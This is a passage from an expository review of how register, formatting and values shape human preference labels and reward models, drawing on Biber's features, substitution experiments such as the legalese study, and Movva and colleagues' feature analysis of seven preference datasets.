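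Nieth and colleagues gave models a description of a situation, instead of a text to continue, and left them to work out how people write in that situation. For a news story, they gave the model a one-sentence summary and told it that it was writing for a British newspaper. Continuing a text is an unusual task, and a model can do it by copying the patterns in that text. They tested seven open instruction-tuned models on conversation, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, short stories and news, with 600 texts per model in each register.

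Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, compares whole collections of texts rather than their averages. It is zero only if the features have the same distribution in both collections, including how they occur together. Two samples of human writing from one register were almost always less than about 0.0025 apart. Every model's texts were further than that from the human texts in every register. Conversation was the hardest register to match, and all seven models were less involved in it than real speakers. Showing a model up to three human examples usually helped only a little.

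Two Qwen models came closest to human writing in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B came closest in research papers and how-to articles. Simple classifiers using the 67 features, one for each register, distinguished human from AI text with 92 to 99% accuracy. A single classifier for all five registers was 88% accurate, which suggests that the features that identify AI text in one register are less useful in another.

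In four of the five registers, the models' texts varied less than the human ones, which may be the most important finding for preference data. If every answer in a dataset comes from such models, annotators who would prefer a looser or more conversational register may never see one, in which case their labels can't reflect that preference.

A reward model trained on "academic" answers from a chatbot may learn the chatbot's conventions rather than those of academics. An analyst could test this by comparing DSP's researcher answers with real academic prose on Biber's dimensions. The GPT-3.5 results give some reason to expect that the researcher answers would match human writing in their field more closely than the poet answers would, but that is a guess until someone measures it. The human texts would need to predate ChatGPT, as those of Nieth and colleagues do, because some of the AI style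 is already appearing in human writing. Colando and colleagues found that students' use of present participles had risen by 0.93 standard deviations between 2021–22 and 2024–25.

### A register-only baseline

The same counts could show how far register alone predicts a preference label. The analyst tags both answers in every pair and standardizes the rates. Then a very simple reward model scores each answer x as a weighted sum of its features:

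r(x) = w₁z₁(x) + w₂z₂(x) + … + w₆₇z₆₇(x)

The model is trained with the same Bradley-Terry formula and ranking loss as ordinary reward models, so whatever the two answers have in common cancels out, including much of the topic set by the question. Its only inputs are counts of features such as contractions and nouns in each answer, not the text itself.

Slow tagging is no longer an obstacle. *Neurobiber* (Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a neural tagger for 96 features that processes about 117,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, fast enough to tag all of DSP in a few minutes. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, is 0.97 to 0.98, but this measures agreement with the same team's rule-based tagger, not with human linguists. The neural tagger would have learned the rule-based tagger's mistakes too.

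In DSP's academic data, each researcher answer appears in four pairs, one against each of the other three roles and one against the Normal answer, so all the pairs from one question must go together into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the baseline could score well by recognising answers from the training set. A second baseline that uses only length and layout can serve as the control for length.

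A full reward model, trained and tested on the same pairs as the register baseline, then shows how much predictive information the text contains beyond the counts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the baseline gets 75 of 100 test pairs right and the full model gets 81. Both are right on 68 pairs, only the baseline on 7, only the full model on 13, and neither on 12. If their successes were unrelated, both would be right on about 61 pairs, so an overlap of 68 suggests that they rely on some of the same features, or that some pairs are easy for any method. The 13 pairs that only the full model gets right are worth reading by hand. The preferences in them might depend on facts, on a giveaway phrase such as "as an experienced researcher", or on something that deserves to be called a value.

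The six-point gap would not measure values alone, because it would also include quality, content selection, vocabulary and every aspect of presentation that the 67 features leave out. A low baseline score would therefore leave most explanations possible.

A variation on the design addresses disagreement between fields. For each pair of answers, the analyst calculates the gap between the two scores under each reward model, then subtracts the business model's gap from the academic model's. A regression shows how much of this difference the register counts account for. If they account for most of it, the models disagree mainly where the answers differ in register. This test addresses the main question more directly than accuracy within one field does.

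No published study appears to have run such a test on preference data with Biber's features. The closest is probably the shortcut check by Ma and colleagues, which used classifiers based on function words, sentence length and punctuation. Function words overlap with several of Biber's features, but counting "that" doesn't distinguish a relative clause from a clause that is the object of "think". The pairs also came from a dataset of personal interests, so there was no particular reason to expect the preferred answers to share a register.

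Other researchers have used simple text features to study human preferences. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a reward model that combines a numerical representation of the text with response length, signs of refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt. The best version of the model reached an AUC of 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but none of the added features measures register. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, relate people's ratings to twelve features, including length, formatting and lexical diversity, and compare only responses to the same prompt, as a register baseline would.

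### What the counts mix up and leave out

Register is hard to measure in short answers. Nieth and colleagues treat Biber's features as stable from about 400 tokens, but DSP's answers average about 140 words, and the median response in Chen and colleagues' data has 57. In a 57-word response, one contraction is a rate of 17.5 per 1,000 words, more than a standard deviation in the invented example above. This noise makes a register baseline look weaker than it should.

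Alkiek and colleagues offer a partial remedy, recording only whether a feature is present. But a longer answer is more likely to contain any given feature, so length still affects the result. Colando and colleagues left out one of Biber's features, the ratio of different words to total words, because it depends so strongly on length. Averages over a whole field are much safer than scores for single answers, since DSP's researcher answers total nearly two million words.

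Register is also correlated with topic. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, each on web text from a single register. The model trained only on how-to instructions did well on questions about physical objects but scored barely above chance on general knowledge. The one trained on narratives did well on questions about social situations but poorly on science. These registers evidently differ in subject matter as well as grammar.

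Comparing two answers to the same question removes only part of this problem, because the answers can still differ in content. If a talk-show host describes an armadillo by telling a story about one, the past-tense verbs raise the narrative score. A baseline that uses this score therefore includes a difference in content.

Texts from one register also vary, and so do the parts of a single text. Colando and colleagues split the student reports from before ChatGPT into fifths and used their classifier to estimate the probability that each fifth came from a student report. The average probability was 97.2% for the middle fifth but only 32.6% for the opening fifth. An answer that is mostly introduction could therefore look like the work of another kind of writer.

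Argamon notes that register analyses generally use words and local grammar and ignore the overall structure of a text. Nieth and colleagues replaced line breaks with spaces in their online texts before counting anything. These methods therefore don't count headings, bullet points or bold type, so a fair test of presentation also needs a Markdown baseline.

The counts also don't measure the position a text takes. "Box-office income is a good measure of a film's worth" would have the same profile if "good" were changed to "poor". But some of the features on Biber's list do indicate attitude. Hedges, amplifiers such as "extremely", and verbs like "must" and "might" show how sure a writer is or what the writer thinks people ought to do. If a baseline shows that academics prefer answers with more "might", this preference about register could equally be a belief about how much certainty the evidence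 allows.

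## When a convention of writing expresses a value

Hedging with words like "might" is one of several features that could be classified as either presentation or values, and the choice can decide the result. If analysts count these features as presentation, most of the difference between fields may look like style, but if they count them as values, the same labels may look like evidence of moral disagreement. Analysts therefore need to settle the classification before calculating the figures.

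### The argument against a clean division

The case against sorting preferences neatly into style and values has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The common features of a register serve the purposes of the situation in which people use it.
2. Fields choose their purposes partly because of what they value.
3. So preferring a field's register can be a way of preferring what the field values.

The first premise, from Biber and Conrad, is that the situation comes before the language, so people use pronouns and questions because they are in a conversation. This is the working assumption of register analysis, and it doesn't extend to genre conventions or matters of taste.

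*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) is the best source for the second premise. It describes ideals of speech for science, democratic politics and creative writing. Scientists want to explain, predict and control things, so they value accuracy and consistency and write their papers in precise language. Storytellers want originality, and breaking the rules may help them achieve it.

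Values also affect how much evidence scientists ask for. No experiment fully verifies a hypothesis, so scientists must decide when the evidence is good enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. If regulators demand a great deal of evidence before they call a chemical toxic, they rarely condemn a safe one, which benefits producers, but they also approve more harmful ones, which hurts consumers. Two panels could read the same data and write "is toxic" and "may be toxic" because they weigh these errors differently. A preference for one phrase over the other would then be a real difference in values.

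However, a scientist may write precisely in a journal, simplify in a school textbook and share hunches with a colleague over lunch, all without any change of values. So the second premise is true only if it includes the word "partly".

The argument also shows only that preferring a register *can* be preferring a value. A person can like the wording without caring about its purpose, or the purpose may reflect a value that every field shares. An academic who likes hedged answers and a manager who likes blunt ones may both value honesty, and differ only because the manager has to decide quickly. The academic's preference then expresses a value, but the two don't disagree about what is good, right or important. The overlap between style and values therefore gives no reason to think that the differences between fields are mostly differences in values.

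### Hard cases

Hedging is probably the strongest candidate for a convention that expresses a value. Hyland's *Writing without conviction?*, an analysis of 26 molecular biology articles, describes hedges as a way to state claims with precision, caution and deference to colleagues. Precision and caution are part of being honest about uncertainty, while deference is closer to good manners. Hedging also benefits the writer, since Hyland notes that it confirms their professional persona and helps to get their claims accepted. A less flattering later definition of his, cited in *Gendered use of hedges in the discussion and conclusion sections*, describes hedges as expressions that writers use to avoid responsibility for the certainty of a claim. A writer can use the same "may" for any of these reasons.

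Medical leaflets use plain language to give patients access to information. *Clear, easy, plain, and simple as keywords for text simplification* explains that the International Plain Language Federation defines plain language by whether the intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. By this definition, a leaflet that confuses patients isn't plain, even if it is full of short words.

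*Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution* (Feinberg, Gajra and colleagues, 2024) found that 192 adults in the US state of Georgia understood a consent document for clinical research significantly better when it was simplified. One in five American adults has low literacy, so someone who prefers the plain version may care about who gets to take part in research.

But people also like simple words because they are pleasant to read. *From complexity to clarity* reviews experiments in which people generally preferred simple synonyms to complex ones, and attributes this to easy reading feeling good. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, patients rated simplified reports above the originals on nearly every item, which fits both explanations.

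Formal address is harder to classify. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models pick up a user's deep values or only shallow preferences. One of its candidates for a shallow preference is whether an AI system uses formal titles or first names. But its list of deep values includes conformity to social expectations and respect for tradition. Someone who prefers titles because they believe young people should show respect to their elders is expressing a value of this kind.

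Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun, for whom civility is about *communicating* respect, tolerance and consideration. People can communicate only with signals that others recognise. If everyone in a town shows respect with titles, a newcomer who uses first names will seem rude, even if the custom is arbitrary. A feature can therefore be wholly conventional and still express a value. It can also express a value that many people reject, as do the displays of deference that caste-based or patriarchal societies may demand.

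On contested topics, a neutral tone can be a form of fairness, and political theorists disagree about how much fairness requires. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe them, liberal theories of democracy place few limits on acceptable speech, while republican theories, which emphasise the common good, have stricter norms of civility. Under the most demanding views, citizens should argue only from assumptions that the whole population shares. A preference for even-handed answers might reflect one of these positions, though most annotators have probably never thought about them. A neutral tone also doesn't guarantee neutral treatment, since an answer can give one side five calm sentences and the other side one.

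Refusing a request is the least a matter of wording, because it withholds content, as in the pet-discipline example. But a refusal can also be curt, apologetic or preachy. If two answers withhold the same information and people choose the less preachy one, they are mainly choosing how the refusal is presented. An analyst who codes "refusal" as a single feature will confuse preferences about how to refuse with preferences about whether to refuse.

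### Conventions without the value

A defender of the clean division can reply that people often keep a convention after forgetting its purpose, or without ever having had the purpose in mind. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) summarises an account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri that helps explain this. People follow a social norm only if others follow it and think they should too, and the prospect of approval or disapproval sustains the norm. A junior researcher who wants to belong to the profession might hedge only because reviewers expect it, and would stop if they no longer did.

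*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes between following a norm because it is convenient and caring about the norm itself, as when a feminist wants to uphold a norm of equality.

A convention is also easy to imitate without the value it expresses. "This supplement may well be the best sleep aid ever discovered" contains a hedge but is still far too confident if the evidence is one small trial. A text that puts "perhaps" in every sentence, even those stating well-established facts, doesn't help the reader tell shaky claims from solid ones. A language model told to sound like a researcher could easily write either.

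These replies are right about many individual choices, but they still don't cleanly separate style from values. One scientist hedges to please reviewers and another to be honest, and they may write the same sentence. Whether a preference for hedging is about style or values depends on the reason for it, which readers can't tell from the text alone.

### A substitution test

An experiment can indirectly test why people in a field prefer a conventional wording. If the wording is supposed to serve some purpose, researchers can offer them another wording that serves it equally well. If people no longer prefer the conventional wording, they probably valued it for its purpose. If they still prefer it, they like something else about it, such as its familiarity or that it signals membership in the field.

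Here are three answers about a sleep supplement:

- **Hedged:** One trial of 40 people suggests that the supplement may improve sleep.
- **Blunt:** One trial of 40 people proves that the supplement improves sleep.
- **Substitute:** The only evidence that the supplement improves sleep is one trial of 40 people.

The substitute has no hedging words, but it warns the reader about the evidence at least as clearly as the hedged answer. Suppose academics choose the hedged answer over the blunt one 80% of the time, and over the substitute 60% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so:

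hedged against blunt: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

hedged against substitute: ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

About 70% of the original gap disappears when the other answer also warns the reader. The remaining 30% is a preference for the hedging words themselves, or for some purpose they serve that the experimenter overlooked.

The reverse experiment keeps the cautious wording but removes its purpose. If academics also prefer "may well be the best sleep aid ever discovered" to the substitute, they are responding to wording that sounds cautious.

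Eric Martínez, Frank Mollica and Edward Gibson ran something close to a substitution test on lawyers, which MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* describes. Legal documents are full of long definitions in the middle of sentences, which make them hard to read. The researchers considered five reasons why lawyers write this way:

- They are so used to legalese that they don't notice how hard it is.
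- They copy old documents.
- They want to sound like lawyers to their colleagues.
- They want to protect their monopoly and their fees.
- The law is too complex for anything simpler.

In the first experiment, more than 100 lawyers remembered about 45% of what they read in legalese and more than 50% of the same material in plain English. In the second, another group of more than 100 rated the plain versions as equally enforceable, better overall and more likely to win a client's agreement. They also said they would be more likely to hire whoever wrote the plain versions. The researchers believe these results leave copying as the only plausible explanation. Lawyers may reuse old contracts because those contracts have already proved enforceable.

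Once plain wording met the legal purpose, then, lawyers preferred it to the legalese they were supposed to favour. A field's typical prose can therefore be a poor guide to what its members prefer. A reward model that learned to favour whatever sounds most like a contract would favour writing that lawyers rate as worse.

In a smaller example from medicine, *Bridging the literacy gap for surgical consents* used a language model to simplify the consent forms of 15 American medical centres. Three of the paper's physician authors judged that the content remained comparable, and a malpractice defence attorney judged that each simplified form was as legally sufficient as its original. These four people's judgments suggest that the simpler forms could replace the originals, but they don't show whether surgeons would still prefer the originals.

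The test works only if the experimenter knows the purpose. MIT News' *MIT study explains why laws are written in an incomprehensible style* describes later research in which cognitive scientists concluded that legalese conveys authority, much as the odd rhymes and archaic terms of a magic spell signal its power. If a law needs to sound authoritative, a plain version that everyone understands may not fully replace it.

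Some conventions have no substitute. Where titles are the only recognised way to show respect, nobody can write an equally respectful answer without them. People's preference for titles will then persist in every version of the experiment, and the experimenter may mistake it for habit. Refusal raises the same problem, because no answer can both provide dangerous instructions and withhold them.

### Desires that people endorse

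Another approach is to ask whether people stand by their preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between levels of desire, which Sider defines in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt called someone with no second-order volitions a "wanton", who doesn't care which desires they act on.

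An annotator might choose an answer because its bullet points look organised, and on reflection wish they had paid more attention to the argument. Another might choose a hedged answer and on reflection be glad that they care about certainty. An ordinary preference label records both choices the same way. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask the annotators for their reasons and whether they endorse those reasons.

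Ashkinaze and colleagues used Frankfurt's distinction to define deep values and shallow preferences. They explained it to 28 crowdworkers, using a preference for blue Skittles over red ones as an example of something you merely want, and being a just person as an example of something you want to want. The crowdworkers then rated pairs of options from each list. Excluding ratings at the exact midpoint, their ratings matched the researchers' classification 70% of the time. Agreement rose to 91% on the items chosen for the benchmark, but the researchers had already dropped candidates that the same crowdworkers found too deep. The 70% is therefore the better guide to how often people might dispute an analyst's coding, even when they have just read the definitions.

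Endorsing a preference also isn't quite the same as holding a value in the sense that matters for comparing fields. A poet may wholeheartedly endorse their own love of rhyme without thinking that anyone who dislikes it is wrong. Philosophers disagree about what endorsement is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) contrasts Frankfurt's account with Gary Watson's, which relies on people's judgments about which actions are worth performing. The junior researcher who hedges to please reviewers could want to be a person who hedges, for the sake of a career, but judge the practice worthless and so not endorse it by Watson's standard.

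Professionals learn their registers, often through years of explicit teaching, but on accounts like Frankfurt's and Watson's, it doesn't matter where an attitude came from. A scientist who hedges because a supervisor insisted on it, and who now thinks the supervisor was right, endorses hedging as fully as someone who arrived at it alone. So evidence that a preference began as a convention doesn't show that it is still only a convention.

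### Standards that belong to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that AI systems should aim at preferences at all. They argue that a preference is thin because it ranks one option above another and leaves out the reason. People's reasons involve richer concepts, such as helpfulness, humour or health, that both describe something and evaluate it.

They also argue that researchers misdescribe most preference labels. Annotators usually answer a question like "How well does this response follow the instructions?" This is a judgment of how good something is *as a thing of its kind*, and the annotator can make it without wanting the response. A lawyer, for example, can pick the better contract for a client without having a personal stake in it.

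They propose that an AI system should follow normative standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. They say a good general assistant doesn't pretend to know which option is best when someone faces a choice between things that are hard to compare. It might also refuse when somebody asks it to harm others directly. Neutrality and refusal would then be part of doing the job properly, whatever a particular user preferred. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, likewise hold that appropriate behaviour depends on the situation, so a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service representative should behave differently.

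This view makes domain-customized reward models look more sensible. An academic reward model could capture what makes a good academic answer, and that standard could include hedging even if academics and managers have identical values. The model would be useful for academic work without anyone having to claim that it represents academics as a group.

But the role-norms view still requires us to separate conventions from values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive or otherwise undesirable, so we can't simply accept a role's existing standards. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which also argues for richer models of value than preferences provide, calls for a way to weed out common practices, such as trends, that have no normative force. Somebody still has to decide whether legalese is part of being a good lawyer. The role-norms view also gives little support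 to the DSP dataset, since no academics or poets negotiated the standards in its prompts.

### How to count borderline features

The same feature can be a habit for one person and a principle for another, so any fixed classification will be wrong for some people. The fairest rule is to put borderline features in their own category, report each one separately, and show how the totals change when they are counted as conventions or as values.

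Suppose an analyst studies 100 disagreements between two fields. Of these, 45 are clearly about presentation, 10 are clearly about values, and 20 are about content selection or quality. The other 25 are borderline: 9 about hedging, 4 about plain language, 2 about formal address, 4 about neutral tone and 6 about refusal. The numbers are again invented.

| Treatment of the 25 borderline cases | Presentation | Values | Content or quality |
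|---|---|---|---|
| All count as presentation | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Neutral tone and refusal count as values, the rest as presentation | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| All count as values | 45 | 35 | 20 |

The claim that most disagreements are about presentation is true only in the top two rows. An analyst who published only the 70 would be reporting a decision about hedging and refusal as if it were a finding about the two fields. Presentation causes more disagreements than values do in all three rows, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the decision.

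A substitution test can justify moving a feature out of the borderline category, but only for the field and purpose it covered. The experiments on lawyers are a good reason to count a preference for legalese in contracts as presentation, but they don't show why academics value the word "might".

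## Statistical analyses of what predicts people's choices

The 100 disagreements in that example are invented, but researchers have hundreds of thousands of real preference labels and can calculate which features of a response correlate with people preferring it. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) does this for seven datasets. Many earlier studies tested features that researchers already suspected mattered, such as length or flattery. This paper's method finds the features in the data, so it can reveal preferences that nobody thought to look for.

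### From pairs to features

Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, the features on which its paired responses differ, from its expressed preferences, the features that also predict which response people chose. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, no number of labels can show whether the annotators would have preferred a religious one.

Movva and colleagues first convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. They then subtract one response's embedding from the other's. The result captures how the two responses differ, but not in a form that a person can read. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, is then trained to reconstruct each of these differences from as few features as possible. The researchers allow 32 features per dataset, and an average of four are active in each pair. A feature's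 sign shows which response has more of it.

Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference between the responses in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model judges which response fits that phrase better in 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate with the feature's values. About 20 of the 32 features in each dataset pass.

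Finally, a logistic regression relates each feature to the labels:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + βz + γl)))

Here z is the feature's value for the pair and l is the difference in word count. Without the length term, features that tend to occur in long answers would look important even if they had no effect of their own. Movva and colleagues convert the coefficient β into a change in win rate. A change of +19 points means that, between responses of equal length, a response wins roughly 60% of the time when it has more of the feature than the other response and 40% of the time when it has less.

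To measure how much the features capture, they also trained an ordinary reward model with three billion parameters on the same labels. On AUC, where guessing scores 0.5, the features averaged 0.672 over five datasets and the reward model averaged 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing. This share ranged from 93% for LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, to 30% for HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic whose annotators picked the more helpful or less harmful response.

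The 67% means that a few dozen describable differences predict most of what a reward model of this size can predict, so the list of features is worth reading. It is not the share of people's preferences that style explains, because the features include topics, kinds of advice and refusals as well as layout and tone.

It also leaves out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. Movva and colleagues removed these because correctness might decide the labels, and the embeddings are unlikely to represent it. In the full datasets, quality would presumably matter more relative to everything else.

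*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries, some of whom explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the active features of the response pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random. Movva and colleagues also compared their method with *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, 2025), in which a language model proposes principles that would reproduce the labels. Of the top 50 features from each method, 43 of theirs and 28 of those from Inverse Constitutional AI were significant predictors.

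However, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) rebuilt the autoencoder for two of the datasets in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* and had difficulty reproducing the published features. Many of the features they found were near duplicates of each other. The broad pattern is therefore more reliable than any single feature.

### What wins and what loses

The table gives examples from all seven datasets. The four not yet described are PRISM, in which 1,396 people rated answers from 21 models; Reddit comments, with upvotes as the labels; PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety; and the mixture of preference data used to train the Tulu 3 models. Movva and colleagues don't sort their features by kind, and another reader might sort some of them differently.

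| Kind | Feature of the response | Dataset | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Prose instead of lists | Community Alignment | −48 |
| Presentation | Headings, lists and bold type | LMArena | +19 |
| Presentation | No Markdown formatting | Tulu 3 | −13 |
| Presentation | Informal language or slang | Reddit | +7 |
| Content selection | Sustainability and eco-friendly options | Community Alignment | −34 |
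| Content selection | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset | Community Alignment | +17 |
| Content selection | Luxury and exclusivity | Community Alignment | −10 |
| Quality | Coherent, fluent language | Tulu 3 | +43 |
| Quality | Substantive answer to the prompt | Tulu 3 | +41 |
| Possible value | Traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | Community Alignment | +17 |
| Possible value | Optimism without social criticism | Community Alignment | +12 |
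| Borderline | Refusal | LMArena | −31 |
| Borderline | Compliance with a harmful request | PKU-SafeRLHF | −34 |
| Borderline | Compliance with a violent or illegal request | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| Borderline | Uncertainty instead of a direct answer | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| Borderline | Neutral, formal tone | PRISM | +9 |
| Borderline | No personal opinion on a controversial topic | PRISM | −14 |

Layout has some of the largest effects, even though the regression already controls for length, which is also a matter of presentation. The features that most resemble values have moderate effects, and they come from Community Alignment, where responses were designed to differ on such features.

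The borderline features have large effects. LMArena's visitors vote against refusals, while in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF the response that complies with a harmful request usually loses. This could reflect different values, but it could also reflect different tasks, since HH-RLHF's annotators were partly looking for the less harmful response, whereas LMArena's visitors judge answers to their own requests, which few people like having refused.

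Whatever its motive, the preference against refusals has consequences beyond style. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the refused requests were for harmful or sexual content, and the winning answer often supplied it. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of 1,000 such pairs and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for the model trained on the original labels. Guessing would score 25%. The new model's other scores were about the same as the original's.

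PRISM's participants seem to want answers that are neutral but not evasive. They favoured neutral discussions of religion. They scored answers that asserted definite opinions 8 points lower, and answers that declined to express any view lower still. A reward model that had learned only to reward cautious wording would score that last group too highly.

The effects of informality and jokes depend most clearly on the setting. Movva and colleagues used a language model to check for the same features in 10,000 response pairs from each of five datasets. An informal tone makes a response more likely to be chosen on LMArena, but in PRISM it has the largest negative effect of any of these features. Flippant jokes help on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF, and a critical stance helps on Reddit but hurts in Community Alignment.

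Biber and Conrad's account of register would predict this. A joke suits a comment thread better than a research session on abortion or religion, and the same person might like it in one and not the other. But the datasets also differ in their participants, prompts and candidate answers, so the comparison can't show that the setting alone made the difference. The comparison also treats Reddit as one place, although its communities differ.

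All of these effects are correlations. If the better chatbots on LMArena also use more headings, headings will predict votes even among visitors who don't care about them. Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn such a feature whether or not it causes anyone's choice, and finding the cause takes an experiment.

### Data that cannot show a value

PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations guided by their values, but generated the answers differently. PRISM drew them from 21 models at a setting that makes the output more random. When asked about abortion, some models gave information and others declined. PRISM's pairs therefore differ mainly in tone, style and whether the model engages with the question.

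For Community Alignment, a single model wrote all four candidate answers to each prompt, with instructions to express diverse values. The answers are fairly uniform in style but differ in content. For example, one recommends luxury and another a small budget, or one is hopeful and another criticises social injustice.

The response pairs in PRISM differed in little besides tone, so an analyst with only its labels might conclude that people care more about tone than about values. An analyst with only Community Alignment's labels might underrate tone, because its pairs varied little in tone. Any finding that preferences are mostly about presentation therefore partly reflects how the responses were generated, especially in DSP, where the system prompts mainly varied the manner of speaking.

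Even so, layout had the largest effect in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to vary values. People chose lists over prose about three times out of four.

Sustainability, which has a loss of 34 points, is a harder case. Movva and colleagues doubt that the loss shows indifference to the environment, since 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. They attribute it to irrelevance. In one of their examples, a user wants ideas for a stylish outfit for a formal event, and the losing answer recommends renting or buying second-hand. In another, a beginner wants help building a website, and the losing answer starts with the environmental impact of web hosting. In both cases, people chose the answer that kept to the task. By this account, the preference is about which content to include, or about relevance, which is part of quality.

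Irrelevance explains the average well, but probably not the whole effect. In a third example, the user asks what is driving the growth of remote work, and concern for the environment is a possible answer. Movva and colleagues also found that the effect of sustainability differs significantly with annotators' politics and country. If the topic were simply irrelevant, people of different politics should penalise it about equally. They don't report which side penalises it more.

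The distinction also matters for training, because a reward model that learns to penalize every mention of sustainability may do so even when the user has asked about the environment. Its scores would then reflect a value that the annotators never expressed.

### Where annotators differ

A feature's average effect on people's choices is a poor guide to how much they disagree, because a taste that everyone shares, such as the lawyers and journalists' preference for plain answers, causes no disagreement. How much the effect varies from person to person is more relevant to differences between groups.

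Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate this variation. Their model gives each annotator a separate coefficient for a feature and assumes that the coefficients follow a normal distribution. The mean of the distribution is the average preference, and its standard deviation, or spread, measures disagreement. These are the five features with the largest spreads:

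| Feature | Mean | Spread | Annotators with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or social critique | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

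Movva and colleagues estimated the 18% themselves, and the other percentages follow from the same normal distribution. Annotators disagree far more about paragraphs versus bullet points than about any other feature. But three features tie for second, and two of those are about content and possibly values.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of whether layout causes *most* of the disagreement. Squaring each feature's spread gives the variance it contributes, and adding up the squares for all 31 features gives the total. Movva and colleagues list the five largest and five smallest spreads, so the other 21 must lie between 0.08 and 0.21. The two layout features then contribute between 17% and 42% of the total. This calculation assumes that an annotator's taste in one feature is unrelated to their taste in another, which is unlikely for two features that both concern prose. Layout is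 still the largest single source of disagreement, but it accounts for less than half of it in a dataset whose makers deliberately varied the content.

Individuals can differ in their preferences even when demographic groups don't, so Movva and colleagues also tested whether each feature's effect differed by age, gender, education, country or politics. They found 17 significant differences. Only four concern layout, one each for age, gender, education and country, and the other 13 concern content.

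The five political differences concern spiritual reflections, sustainability, community ties, technology and food, and none involves layout. Countries differ over traditional choices that respect authority, which is about as close to a value as any feature on the list. The published tests show that these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but not how large they are, and they compare demographic groups rather than professions. Even so, these differences are the study's best evidence against the idea that groups differ mostly in the presentation they prefer.

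Movva and colleagues then used the layout result to personalise a model by layout preference alone. They fitted a common model to annotators who had rated few conversations. For each more active annotator, they added a personal coefficient for prose versus lists, learned from up to 16 of their conversations. This improved AUC on the person's remaining choices by up to 1.1%. When few conversations were available, pairs that differed sharply in layout were more useful than random pairs.

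Personalising only the layout produces a small gain, and personalising everything might produce a larger one. But changing only the layout lets a user have paragraphs without also getting answers that cater to their politics, and nobody could mistake a layout setting for a representation of the user's values.

### The model behind the answer

Verhoeven and colleagues studied what reward models learn from individual pairs of responses in PRISM and Community Alignment. Their measure, counterfactual memorization, compares the probability of the response a person chose under a reward model trained with that pair and under one trained without it.

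memorization = P(chosen response wins | pair in training) − P(chosen response wins | pair not in training)

For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on different subsets, leaving each person's pairs out of five of them. Suppose models trained with a pair give the person's choice a probability of 0.9, and models trained without it give 0.4. The difference of 0.5 suggests that the models trained with the pair memorized it as an exception to their general rules. If both probabilities are 0.9, the difference is zero because the rules the models learned from other pairs already cover this one.

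A small neural network predicted the memorization scores from 84 features of each response, including length, emotion, politeness, flattery and refusal. It also used information about who had judged each response and which model had written it.

In PRISM, the strongest determinant was which model wrote the response. The average size of its contribution was 0.45, compared with 0.25 for how strongly the person preferred the response and 0.20 for length and complexity. The reward models' input didn't include the names of the models that wrote the responses, so they must have picked up on the model's identity from the text. They tended to give higher scores to responses from the models that people favoured. When someone chose a response from a less popular model, the reward models often predicted the wrong choice unless that pair had been in their training data.

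Yang and colleagues' judges made similar errors with descriptions of emotions in videos. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute the pattern to each model's idiosyncrasies of style. That is plausible, but a popular model may also be more accurate and helpful than an unpopular one. Model identity reflects both presentation and quality, so its importance doesn't show how much each contributes.

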